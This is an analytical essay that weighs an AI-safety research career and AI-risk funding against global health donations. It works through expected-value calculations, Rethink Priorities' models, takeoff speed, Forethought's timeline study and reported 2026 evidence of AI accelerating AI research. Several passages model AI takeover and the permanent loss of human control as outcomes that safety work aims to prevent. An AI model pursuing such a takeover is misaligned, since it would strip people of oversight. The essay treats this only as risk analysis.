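With 90 billion people at stake, any one input could be about 25 times too high and the career would still match the donations. With 8 billion, a single input that is 2.2 times too high would reverse the result. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is just above the break-even risk of 0.34%.

The estimate of the number of people at stake rests on some data. Hazem takes births per generation from United Nations figures and divides them by an assumed risk of extinction from other causes, which he sets deliberately high at 2% per generation. Experts put that risk at about 3% per century, or roughly 0.75% per generation, which would raise the number at stake to 228 billion. The productivity discount also rests on data, from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive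 half of the researchers produced 15% of the output. However, that study covered tenured academics rather than new safety researchers.

The 30% is a guess. Hazem notes that applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, are growing by 80% a year, while the number of people who go on to work in the field is growing by only 25%. Hazem takes this as evidence that newcomers are not fully replaceable. It could as easily mean the opposite, since a program with many more applicants than places can quickly fill any place that opens up.

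The figure of 5% per doubling has the weakest support. It comes from a comment on Jordan Taylor's 2022 career calculator, which counted many more future people and gave more optimistic results. Taylor at first divided the chance that the whole field prevents a disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average effect of a researcher, while someone choosing a career needs to know the effect of adding one more. If 1,000 researchers have some chance of success, 500 would probably have much more than half that chance. The commenter suggested spreading the effect over successive doublings of the work done and supposed that each doubling might contribute 5% to 10%, and Hazem adopted the low end of that range.

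Under a rule of this kind, each newcomer's effect is inversely proportional to the work already done, so a researcher who joins a field twice as large achieves half as much. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* starts from a similar idea, that cost-effectiveness "maybe scales with the inverse of the amount invested." It uses this to argue that the next dollar may be better spent on making AI good for animals than on AI safety in general, which gets far more money.

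Diminishing returns are plausible, but they are compatible with 5%, 0.5% or 0.05% per doubling. A rough check is to apply the rule to the past. Going from 100 researcher-years to 15,000 takes about seven doublings, which at 5% each would remove 31% of the original risk. Someone who doubts that the field will have achieved that much by then should use a lower number.

### How much of the risk a billion dollars removes

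*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, shows how much a result can depend on this one guess. Its low estimate is that a year of safety research saves about 40 years of life, or one person. Its middle estimate is a million years of life, or one person for every five minutes of work. The middle estimate is about 25,000 times the low one:

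- The low estimate assumes that the field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%. The middle one assumes a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%, which is 250 times as much.
- The middle estimate has four times fewer researchers to share the credit, and they take a quarter of the time (5 years instead of 20). Together, these make another factor of 16.
- The middle estimate also counts about six times as many years of life, because it includes population growth and longer lives, and puts extinction sooner.

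The post applies the 5% cut to all the years of life at stake without multiplying by a baseline risk, as if everyone would otherwise die. If the baseline risk is 10%, the middle estimate becomes one life saved for every 50 minutes of work, which is still a large effect.

The next table converts several estimates into the share of the risk that $1 billion removes. For estimates that count people instead of money, it again uses the invented cost of $200,000 per researcher-year. The last column shows how high the baseline risk must be for AI risk work to match the cost per life saved of GiveWell's most expensive listed program, $5,500, counting only people now alive.

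| Estimate | What it assumes | Share of the risk removed by $1 billion | Baseline risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazem | 5% per doubling of 15,000 researcher-years | 2.1% | 0.11% |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1% for $1 billion | 1% | 0.23% |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle | 2.5% for 12,500 researcher-years | 1% | 0.23% |
| Rethink Priorities, AI megaproject | 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion | 0.03% to 0.075% | 3% to 8% |
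| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low | 0.01% for 200,000 researcher-years | 0.00025% | Impossible (over 100%) |

At the superforecasters' 0.38%, AI work beats the health program on the top three estimates and loses on the other two. At the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers, it also beats the health program on the more favorable version of Rethink Priorities' estimate. If only people now alive are counted, much of the dispute is about whether a billion dollars removes around 1% of the risk or less than 0.1%. The three estimates near 1% are not independent confirmation of each other, because each is a guess by someone who had little more evidence than the others.

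### Rethink Priorities' model

Rethink Priorities built its cross-cause model in 2023 to compare health programs, animal campaigns and work on existential risk. The unit of comparison is disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) averted per $1,000, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or death. The model runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 sets of inputs, drawn from ranges that users can change.

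For health programs, Rethink Priorities takes estimates from GiveWell and others and adds a margin of uncertainty. For existential risk, it uses a simulation. Each run determines whether the project has any effect, whether the effect is good or bad, when humanity dies out, and how many people live before then. By default, the simulation stops counting after 1,000 years, limits the population to what the Earth can support, and assumes that a project changes the risk for a few decades at most.

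The model's example of a very large AI safety project, costing at least $8 billion, has a 97.3% chance of doing nothing. If it does something, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it. That leaves a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm. On the default settings, one run gave these results:

| Option | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Range across attitudes to risk |
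|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 1 to 2 |
| Health program at GiveWell's minimum standard | 21 | 16 to 21 |
| Very good health program | 39 | 31 to 39 |
| AI safety megaproject | 154 | −56 to 154 |
| Campaigns for chickens | 719 | 221 to 717 |

More than 99.6% of the simulated AI projects made no difference. This is higher than 97.3% because a project can change the risk without changing the outcome. Most of the time, humanity would have survived anyway or would have died out despite the project.

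A donor who follows expected value and accepts these defaults would choose the AI project over the health program. The project's advantage probably depends on people born over the next thousand years. The 8 billion people now alive have very roughly 320 billion years of life left, while a population of 10 billion that starts a century from now and lasts 1,000 years would live about 10 trillion. Counting only people now alive could therefore eliminate a sevenfold lead, although the model also includes the benefit of preventing catastrophes short of extinction.

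With a longer time horizon, the simulation becomes unstable. Suppose a project has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction. A batch of 150,000 runs contains 1.5 successes on average, and about 22% of batches contain none. A single extreme run can then determine the batch's average, and if the project backfires in that run, the average is negative. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of runs. It also found that nearly all the value depends on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. It found that including the possibility of fast expansion makes work on existential risk look extremely cost-effective, almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion is.

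One commenter thought the defaults undervalue the long-run future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another noticed that preventing natural disasters scored about as well as AI safety, although natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction, and concluded that the defaults deserved little trust. A member of the team agreed. The team had hoped to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion but couldn't agree on the values, and now advises users to choose their own.

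Rethink Priorities also lists problems that better inputs wouldn't fix. The model may leave out something important or combine the inputs in the wrong way, and giving each input a range of values doesn't capture either error. It leaves out futures in which people survive but that are as bad as extinction. It also counts the effects of existential-risk work over a thousand years but omits most indirect effects of health programs, such as faster economic growth, so it doesn't treat the two equally.

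### Dividing the money

Rethink Priorities' newer model doesn't pick a single winner. It supports a fund, launched in May 2026, that divides donations among eight other funds. They include GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Frontier AI Fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities describes the method as follows:

- Researchers estimate each fund's benefits in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and adjust them for eight attitudes to risk.
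- They define several worldviews. Each has its own values for human and animal welfare, its own discount for later benefits and its own attitude to risk. Some also lower the scores of funds that don't work on AI, to allow for a near-term AI catastrophe.
- The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more.
- It does this with up to nine ways of combining the worldviews and averages the results, giving more weight to the methods that the researchers trust more.

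If a donor divides money among worldviews in proportion to their confidence in each, both AI safety and global health can receive money even if one has a much higher expected value. Suppose a donor has 60% confidence in a worldview that favors AI work and 40% in one that favors health. The donor would then give 40% of the money to health. If the donor instead added up each option's scores, weighted by confidence, everything might go to AI because its scores are so large.

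Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause requires extreme confidence in one's moral views and estimates, and that extra money in any area eventually does less good. The second point matters much more for $200 million than for $10,000, which is too little to use up a fund's best opportunities. A small donor's reasons for splitting the money are therefore mostly moral uncertainty or dislike of risk.

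The effect of an additional dollar is still hard to estimate with the new model. In a discussion of Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, a commenter pointed out that the figures for hen campaigns were averages for past spending. Laura Duffy replied that these were the best figures available. For one of the two sources, the researchers had cut the estimate by 70% to allow for lower returns today, which Duffy called a rough guess. Marginal effects must be much harder to estimate for AI safety than for these campaigns, where people can count the hens.

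Another commenter worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and that this might affect the many judgments in the model. Davis answered that no organization in effective altruism is free of bias, and that publishing the inputs lets critics point to the ones they think are wrong. That is a fair answer for inputs such as the moral weight of a hen, but it helps less with AI safety, where a critic may have no better number to offer.

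### Inputs that move together

The break-even table changes one input and holds the others fixed, which is misleading when a single fact affects several inputs.

Changing the date of human-level AI in Hazem's calculator from 2033 to around 2040 raises the expected lives saved from 1,650 to about 1,870, if the field grows by 21% a year, the rate Hazem cites for technical research. The graduate would have about 10.6 working years instead of 3.6, and the 10.6 years count as 7.3 years of average work. If nothing else changed, the expected lives saved would rise to about 7,100. But other people would also work during the seven extra years, raising the field's total from 15,000 researcher-years to about 57,000 and removing nearly all of that gain.

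The baseline risk and the effect of research may also be linked. In the following invented example, safety is equally likely to be a hard problem or an easy one:

- **If it is hard,** the risk is 20%, and a doubling of research removes 1% of it, or 0.2 percentage points.
- **If it is easy,** the risk is 1%, and a doubling removes 10% of it, or 0.1 percentage points.

The true expected reduction is 0.15 percentage points. Multiplying the average risk (10.5%) by the average effect (5.5%) gives 0.58 points, nearly four times the true figure. If research instead removed a larger share of the risk when the risk was high, multiplying the averages would underestimate the reduction.

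Rethink Priorities gave a reason to expect some link of this kind in reply to a commenter who said that an $8 billion project should have more than a 3% chance of success. If the technical problem is too hard, even a very large budget may not solve it, and if it is easy, other people will solve it without the project. The money matters most when the difficulty is between these extremes. Even then, companies and governments have to adopt the solution.

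Most of the models here draw or choose each input separately. Another career calculator, in *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, assumes that progress in AI and safety are independent. Its author calls this "vastly inaccurate," because advanced AI could speed up safety research. Rethink Priorities gives a more worrying example, in which projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space. The expected value of existential-risk work could then be hugely negative, even if most projects help.

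Changing inputs in groups gives a better test than changing them one at a time. A person can describe two or three scenarios, such as AI arriving early with a small safety field or late with a large one, and choose all the inputs to fit each. This prevents combinations that nobody believes, though it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

### A series of favorable guesses

Hazem argues that rejecting a career in AI safety requires holding many skeptical views at once, which would be overconfident. These views include a risk below 0.38%, an effect below 3% per doubling and a high chance that someone else would do the work. The argument is weak because small changes to the estimates multiply, so a person could reject the career without holding an extreme view on any of them.

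If we use the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, an effect of 3% per doubling and a 15% share of work that counts, and include only people now alive, the career saves about 22 lives in expectation. That is equal to donating about $34,000 a year, which many well-paid graduates could manage. With a 5% risk, a 10% effect, a 60% share and 90 billion people at stake, the career saves about 44,000 lives in expectation. The second estimate is about 2,000 times the first, and a reasonable person could defend either set of inputs.

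Slightly optimistic inputs also compound when multiplied. If five inputs are each twice as high as they should be, the product is 32 times too high. Someone who checks the inputs separately may find nothing wrong, because a factor of two looks small beside the uncertainty in each. Deliberately low inputs compound in the same way, so a series of cautious choices can make valuable work look worthless.

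People can also inflate an estimate by adding up small probabilities. Suppose someone lists five ways a career might help, such as research, recruiting or advising a government, and gives each a one-in-50-million chance of preventing a catastrophe because that seems too small to argue about. The total is one in ten million, more than five times the difference made in Hazem's calculation. The list is one-sided if nobody looks as hard for ways the career might do harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Hazem's post that making the effect positive is the whole difficulty.

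### Medians and means

Expected value requires the mean of each uncertain quantity, but people who make a best guess often give the median, the value they think is as likely to be too high as too low. If the quantity could be ten times higher or ten times lower than the guess, the mean is well above the median, because the high values raise the average much more than the low ones lower it.

The lognormal distribution is a common way to describe such a quantity. The ratio of its mean to its median is:

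**mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. If the quantity has a 90% chance of lying between a tenth of the median and ten times the median, σ is about 1.4 and the mean is 2.7 times the median.

An estimate might multiply three independent factors of this kind, such as the baseline risk, the effect of research and the number of people at stake. Because both medians and means multiply, the mean of the product is 2.7³, or about 19, times its median. Someone who uses the medians as best guesses and calls their product an expected value therefore understates the expected value by that factor.

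Rethink Priorities' work on hen campaigns includes a mild case of this. An evaluator had estimated that one charity's campaigns helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar, with a best guess of 11. Duffy fitted a lognormal distribution to the range and got a mean of 14. She couldn't tell whether the best guess was a mean or a median. The difference is small for one input with a 22-fold range, but it grows quickly with wider ranges and more inputs.

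Replacing medians with means makes AI work look better, but the extra value comes from unlikely results. In the example with three factors, the product exceeds its mean only about 11% of the time, and the highest 5% of results supply about 78% of the expected value. If an analyst drops those results as unrealistic, the mean falls from 19 times the median to about 4 times. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found that results too rare and extreme to fit on its charts could account for much of the expected value of even fairly ordinary projects.

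This makes the choice of distribution very important, and there is little evidence to guide it. A lognormal distribution can't be exactly right for a baseline risk, since it allows values above 100%. People also tend to choose the ends of a range by feel. If someone widens each factor's 90% range from between a tenth and ten times the median to between a twentieth and twenty times, the mean of the product rises from 19 to about 145 times its median. This makes the case for AI work more than seven times stronger, though the person may see the wider ranges as more modest about what they know.

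Averaging the cost per life across possible outcomes creates a different error. If a $10,000 project is equally likely to save one life or ten, it saves 5.5 lives in expectation, at about $1,800 each. Averaging the two possible costs per life, $10,000 and $1,000, gives $5,500, about three times the correct figure. If there is any chance that the project saves nobody, the average cost per life is infinite. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' simulated AI projects do nothing, so it prefers to report the good done per $1,000.

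## Takeoff speed and the arrival of advanced AI

In the career calculation, moving the date of human-level AI changed both how long a graduate could work and how much research everyone else would do. Takeoff speed affects more of the inputs: the baseline risk, how much safety work other people do, how much of today's research will still apply when the danger arrives, and how good the future is likely to be if people avoid a catastrophe.

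### How speed changes the inputs

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks most disagreement about AI risk is now about takeoff speed. A decade ago, people argued about whether human-level AI was 20 years away or more than a century. Today, even many people who doubt the danger expect human-level AI within ten years, but don't expect it to change the physical world quickly.

As a test, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

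On the fast view, AI improves its own software and far surpasses human ability within months. It then takes months, weeks or days to develop technology that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate physical work, including making its own chips, so the same change takes years. Many skeptics expect no takeoff, and think AI will speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

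These views imply very different baseline risks. If a six-month lead in AI brings a lead of centuries in weapons, an AI that turned against people could probably kill them all. If AI only speeds up research a little, it is much less likely to be able to do so. Two people who agree about when human-level AI will arrive may therefore give different figures for the baseline risk because they disagree about what happens in the following year.

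Takeoff speed also affects how much today's research contributes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect much more safety work in a slow takeoff. They also think that today's researchers are nearsighted, because they don't know what form the dangerous systems will take, so some of their work may not help. Researchers in a slow takeoff could study the real systems, which might make their work several times more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much work as was done beforehand, and that each unit is three times as useful. The early work then contributes about 0.3% of the total value.

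### Prepare for a fast takeoff, aim for a slow one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people doing technical safety research should mostly plan for a fast takeoff, because early work makes the largest difference in that case. But people choosing a strategy should try to make a slow takeoff more likely rather than assume a fast one, because their decisions affect which one happens.

The two aims can conflict, as they do for neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clearer design, which would make it more dangerous in a fast takeoff. People worried about AI safety have opposed it for that reason. But a system that nobody understands may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that this might be reason enough to prefer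 it. Giving up that much control is a large sacrifice for extra time, and the argument depends on the opacity slowing the system down as much as it hinders the people trying to control it.

The advice on technical research assumes that an extra unit of work does more when there is little other work. A commenter asked whether this depends on how hard the problem is, since the first efforts on a very hard problem might achieve almost nothing. The table compares two invented problems, in both of which 100 units of work give a 50% chance of success. A fast takeoff leaves time for 1 unit, a slow one leaves time for 100, and a donor can pay for one more unit.

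| Chance of success after *W* units of work | Gain from one more unit, fast takeoff | Gain from one more unit, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| *W* ÷ (*W* + 100) | 0.97 percentage points | 0.25 percentage points |
| *W*² ÷ (*W*² + 100²) | 0.03 percentage points | 0.50 percentage points |

With the formula in the top row, the donor achieves about four times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. With the other formula, in which the chances of success improve only after a lot of work, the donor achieves about 17 times as much in a slow takeoff.

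A reply to the commenter accepts that the problem's difficulty matters but recommends only a modest adjustment, because none of the arguments about how hard it is seem robust. The reply also says that if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, an extra unit of work probably still does more when little work exists. Both formulas in the table give such a curve, but only the gentler one supports this claim. Anyone who thinks AI safety needs a large body of research before any of it works has good reason to reject the advice.

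Planning for a fast takeoff also rules out some useful early work. Training new researchers and building organizations can take years to produce results, so they are most valuable if takeoff is slow.

It is also uncertain whether a slow takeoff is better. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect it to leave many competing AI systems instead of one dominant one. This would spread power more evenly and make the outcome depend less on a single system behaving well, but they don't claim that it is better overall. According to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the years just before superhuman AI may also be unusually dangerous. AI might help people design new diseases before it can protect anyone from them, and great powers might go to war over who gets the technology. A longer transition means more years of exposure to both risks.

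### A worked example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the baseline risk is 20% in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one. A research project removes 1% of the risk if takeoff is fast and 0.1% if it is slow, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord would expect. It therefore lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points in a fast takeoff and 0.005 points in a slow one. The overall effect depends on how likely each is:

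**10% chance of fast takeoff: (0.1 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.005) = 0.0245 points**

**50% chance of fast takeoff: (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.005) = 0.1025 points**

Raising the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to 50% makes the project about four times as effective. A training program whose students need several years to become useful might have the opposite shares, removing 0.1% of the risk in a fast takeoff and 1% in a slow one.

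| Chance of fast takeoff | Project works best in a fast takeoff | Project works best in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0245 points | 0.047 points |
| 50% | 0.1025 points | 0.035 points |

The same change in belief now lowers the project's effect by about a quarter, even though it raises the baseline risk from 6.5% to 12.5%. Someone who becomes more worried about AI after reading about fast progress may therefore have less reason to fund some kinds of safety work.

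The example also shows why Cotton-Barratt and Ord want strategy to favor a slow takeoff. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow takeoff lowers the overall risk by 0.15 points. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, that is six times the effect of the project that works best in a fast takeoff. A campaign that made a fast takeoff 0.16 points less likely would achieve as much as the project, but a campaign that backfired by the same amount would cancel the project's effect. People also have less experience changing the speed of a technology than doing research.

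### Spending early within a takeoff

Timing matters during a takeoff as well as before it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that, at full speed, takes 18 months to go from automating its programming to having AI better than the top human experts. The company uses 50% of its computing power for developing more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

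In the model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. Some of the danger builds up with each month that a capable AI system is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability, however quickly it happens. Slower development adds months of exposure, which increases the first kind of danger but not the second. It also gives researchers more time to learn about safety. That knowledge lowers all the danger that comes later, so gaining it early protects people for longer.

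Gan tests a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly near the start of the takeoff. Customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff. The policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51% if the chance at full speed is 75%, and to 14% if it is 25%.

In both results, the policy cuts *H*, the total danger over time, roughly in half. The chance of catastrophe in models of this kind is 1 − e^(−*H*), so halving *H* lowers a 5% risk to 2.5%, a 75% risk to 50% and a 99% risk to 90%. The largest reduction, 25 percentage points, comes at a baseline of 75%. Above that, the same research reduces the risk by less because the remaining danger is usually enough to cause a catastrophe anyway. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff would almost certainly end in catastrophe should therefore expect less from early work than someone who puts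 the risk near 75%.

Gan describes these results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk, not as estimates. They also concern what a regulator could require a company to do with its computers. A donor can't buy such a rule directly, so they would need to multiply its benefit by the chance of getting it adopted.

### Three possible arrival dates

Forethought looks at timelines as well as speed. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later dates probably go with slower takeoffs, partly because both follow if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive. Forethought calls the expected impact of a person's work, given one of these dates, its leverage. For work that aims to prevent AI from taking over:

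**leverage = (reduction in takeover risk) × (value of the future without a takeover)**

People who argue that AI risk work matters most if AI arrives soon usually consider only how much they can reduce the risk. To estimate the value of the future as well, two researchers each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe derails civilization, that enough people with good values have influence, and that those people avoid locking in their mistakes and cooperate with others. They measured the value on a scale from 0, for a future after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best future people could achieve.

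| Researcher | AI research automated by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will both give 2035 the highest value. Mia's value for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027 and 93% higher than for 2045, while Will's is 54% and 58% higher, respectively. The main problem with 2027 is a greater risk that a few people seize power during a sudden takeoff. The main problem with 2045 is that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, are more likely to control the leading AI systems by then.

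If someone planning for the 2035 case could lower its takeover risk by 1 percentage point, these figures imply that they would have more leverage planning for the 2027 case only if they could lower its risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately meet this condition. The risk is probably higher if AI arrives soon, fewer people are working on it, and many safety researchers have close ties to the companies now in the lead. Funders, by contrast, have more leverage if AI arrives around 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. By then they could train more people and might be able to use AI systems as researchers, which would let them spend far more without finding and training staff.

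The supply of money and people can also grow in the meantime. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times larger after the eight extra years to 2035, and roughly 6 to 55 times larger after the 18 extra years to 2045. This assumes the movement keeps its money, members and aims.

Some people try to improve the future on the assumption that no AI takeover happens, for example by making it harder for a small group to use AI in a coup. Their work has value only if people avoid a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if advanced AI arrives later. It tentatively advises them to plan for advanced AI arriving around 2045.

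Forethought calls the study a rough research note, and says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given the highest value to short timelines. The table supports that caution, because Mia's figures are three to five times Will's in every column, a much larger gap than any between the dates. The differences between dates also have little effect on the worked example. If the fast takeoff there also led to a future worth a third less, as Will's figures for 2027 and 2035 suggest, the increase in the project's effect would fall from a factor of 4.2 to 3.9.

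Leverage also leaves out how likely each date is. A funder who has twice as much leverage in the 2035 case, but thinks 2027 is three times as likely, should still plan mainly for 2027.

### How fast AI research is moving

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps them build the next generation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's AI agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that the agents also failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

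Doubling the success rate doesn't mean research goes twice as fast. If a project needs three such tasks in a row and the results are independent, agents with a 46% success rate would finish it unaided about 10% of the time. People still have to find and repair the failures, and the tasks that agents do badly can delay the rest.

Google DeepMind found less of an effect. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term here means AI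 helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because AI could contribute a lot to recent gains without speeding up progress if progress would otherwise have slowed. Cotra describes some skeptics as expecting this.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

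Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the main estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may not represent ordinary research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check their reasoning.

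### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. This fits METR's figures if the causes of the acceleration multiply, since a total acceleration of 2 then gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. A total of 1.4 gives 1.3, and METR's full range gives between 1.1 and 2.3.

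All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. If both happen in 2027, they will be less than a year apart, which is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of a fast takeoff.

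The forecasters used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste, meaning its judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
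| Extend the growth in how much each capability gain speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model of AI that improves its own software | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods use figures from the same company. The full model also gives a later date if its runs must match the smaller speed-up of about 1.2 that the group estimates for May 2026.

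The 1.7-fold speed-up surprised the group as well. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group mainly treats this as a sign that the old model was wrong. But because the result seemed so unlikely and the measurement is so uncertain, measurement error may explain part of it.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised that figure to about 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*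 that their timelines had barely changed. By November, they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a donor should expect this one to change again before a three-year grant ends.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Extrapolations from benchmarks suggest that AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as the real tasks it completes with an 80% success rate at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by factors of more than 100. This is good evidence against using benchmark task lengths to predict when AI will automate research. It is weaker evidence against the November forecast, because the group had already moved toward estimating how much AI speeds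 up its users. But METR's study also relies heavily on well-defined tasks, so part of the objection still applies.

Other forecasters have also shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Both were reevaluating their views after the same METR report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

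If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, how that affects the case for safety work depends on when a person can start. A researcher who can start today may be working in the most important year. The student in the career calculation graduates in 2029 and would have no working years, so the career would save nobody in expectation, however high the baseline risk.

### What a health donation is worth if AI arrives soon

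Short timelines also affect the other side of the comparison. The career calculator's discount on health donations combines three cases:

| What happens | Probability | Share of the donation's value that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI goes well and solves problems such as malaria within a few years | 28.5% | 10% |
| An AI catastrophe kills the child about two years after the donation saves them | 0.2% | 3% |
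| Human-level AI has not arrived | 71.3% | 100% |

Weighting each share by its probability gives 74%, so the calculator puts the cost of saving a life at $5,400 instead of $4,000. The 10% is a guess that allows for some delay before AI's solutions reach the people who need them.

The discount depends on the date of the donation. The 74% matches the calculator's result for money given in the middle of the career, around 2031, while its result for money given at graduation implies about 80%. The discount should be smaller still for a donation today. A mosquito net lasts about three years, and a cure that AI discovers in 2033 can't save a child who would have died of malaria in 2027. The chance that a catastrophe later kills the child still reduces the donation's value, but only slightly on the calculator's figures.

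Suppose someone with shorter timelines assigns a 60% chance to AI going well by the time of the donation, 10% to catastrophe and 30% to human-level AI not having arrived. The donation then keeps about 36% of its value, and the cost of saving a life rises to roughly $11,000. That is less than three times the original figure, whereas estimates of how much AI risk $1 billion removes differ by a factor of thousands. The discount therefore won't decide the comparison unless a person is almost certain that advanced AI is imminent.

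The calculator also omits an effect in the other direction. If AI goes well, a child saved just before it arrives could have a much longer and richer life than is normal today. Saving that child would then be worth more than usual, unless AI would have arrived in time to save them anyway.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities considered a stronger claim, that short timelines make work on other causes almost useless. Some people believe this because they expect AI to solve every other problem. The researchers reply that saving lives for five years is worthwhile even if AI ends malaria in the sixth. They also doubt that more intelligence is always what a problem needs. Scientists have already developed excellent treatments for HIV, for example, but political changes in the United States have cut off much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them, which is estimated to cause 14 million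 deaths between 2025 and 2030.

Malaria may still be one of the easier problems for AI, since no industry profits from keeping the disease alive. Factory farming is harder, because meat companies will have AI too. So it is reasonable to expect less need for malaria charities after a successful transition to advanced AI, but not to stop buying bed nets before then.

Others think that nothing else matters if AI kills everyone. The researchers answer that if the chance of this is 10%, global health work keeps most of its value in the other 90% of cases. Still others would save their money until the effects of AI become clear, but charities that stop work lose staff and knowledge they can't quickly replace. Uncertainty about those effects also makes it hard to know which AI projects will help.

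These are good answers to the claim that health work becomes useless, but they don't show that it is as valuable as AI work. The researchers deliberately set that question aside. One commenter objected that this comparison is the main reason people give for putting AI first. Another proposed a more moderate claim, that AI lowers the value of other work by 50% to 90%. The researchers didn't want to replace one general rule with another, because AI can also make some projects more valuable. For example, limiting access to the ingredients of biological weapons matters more once AI can explain how to use them.

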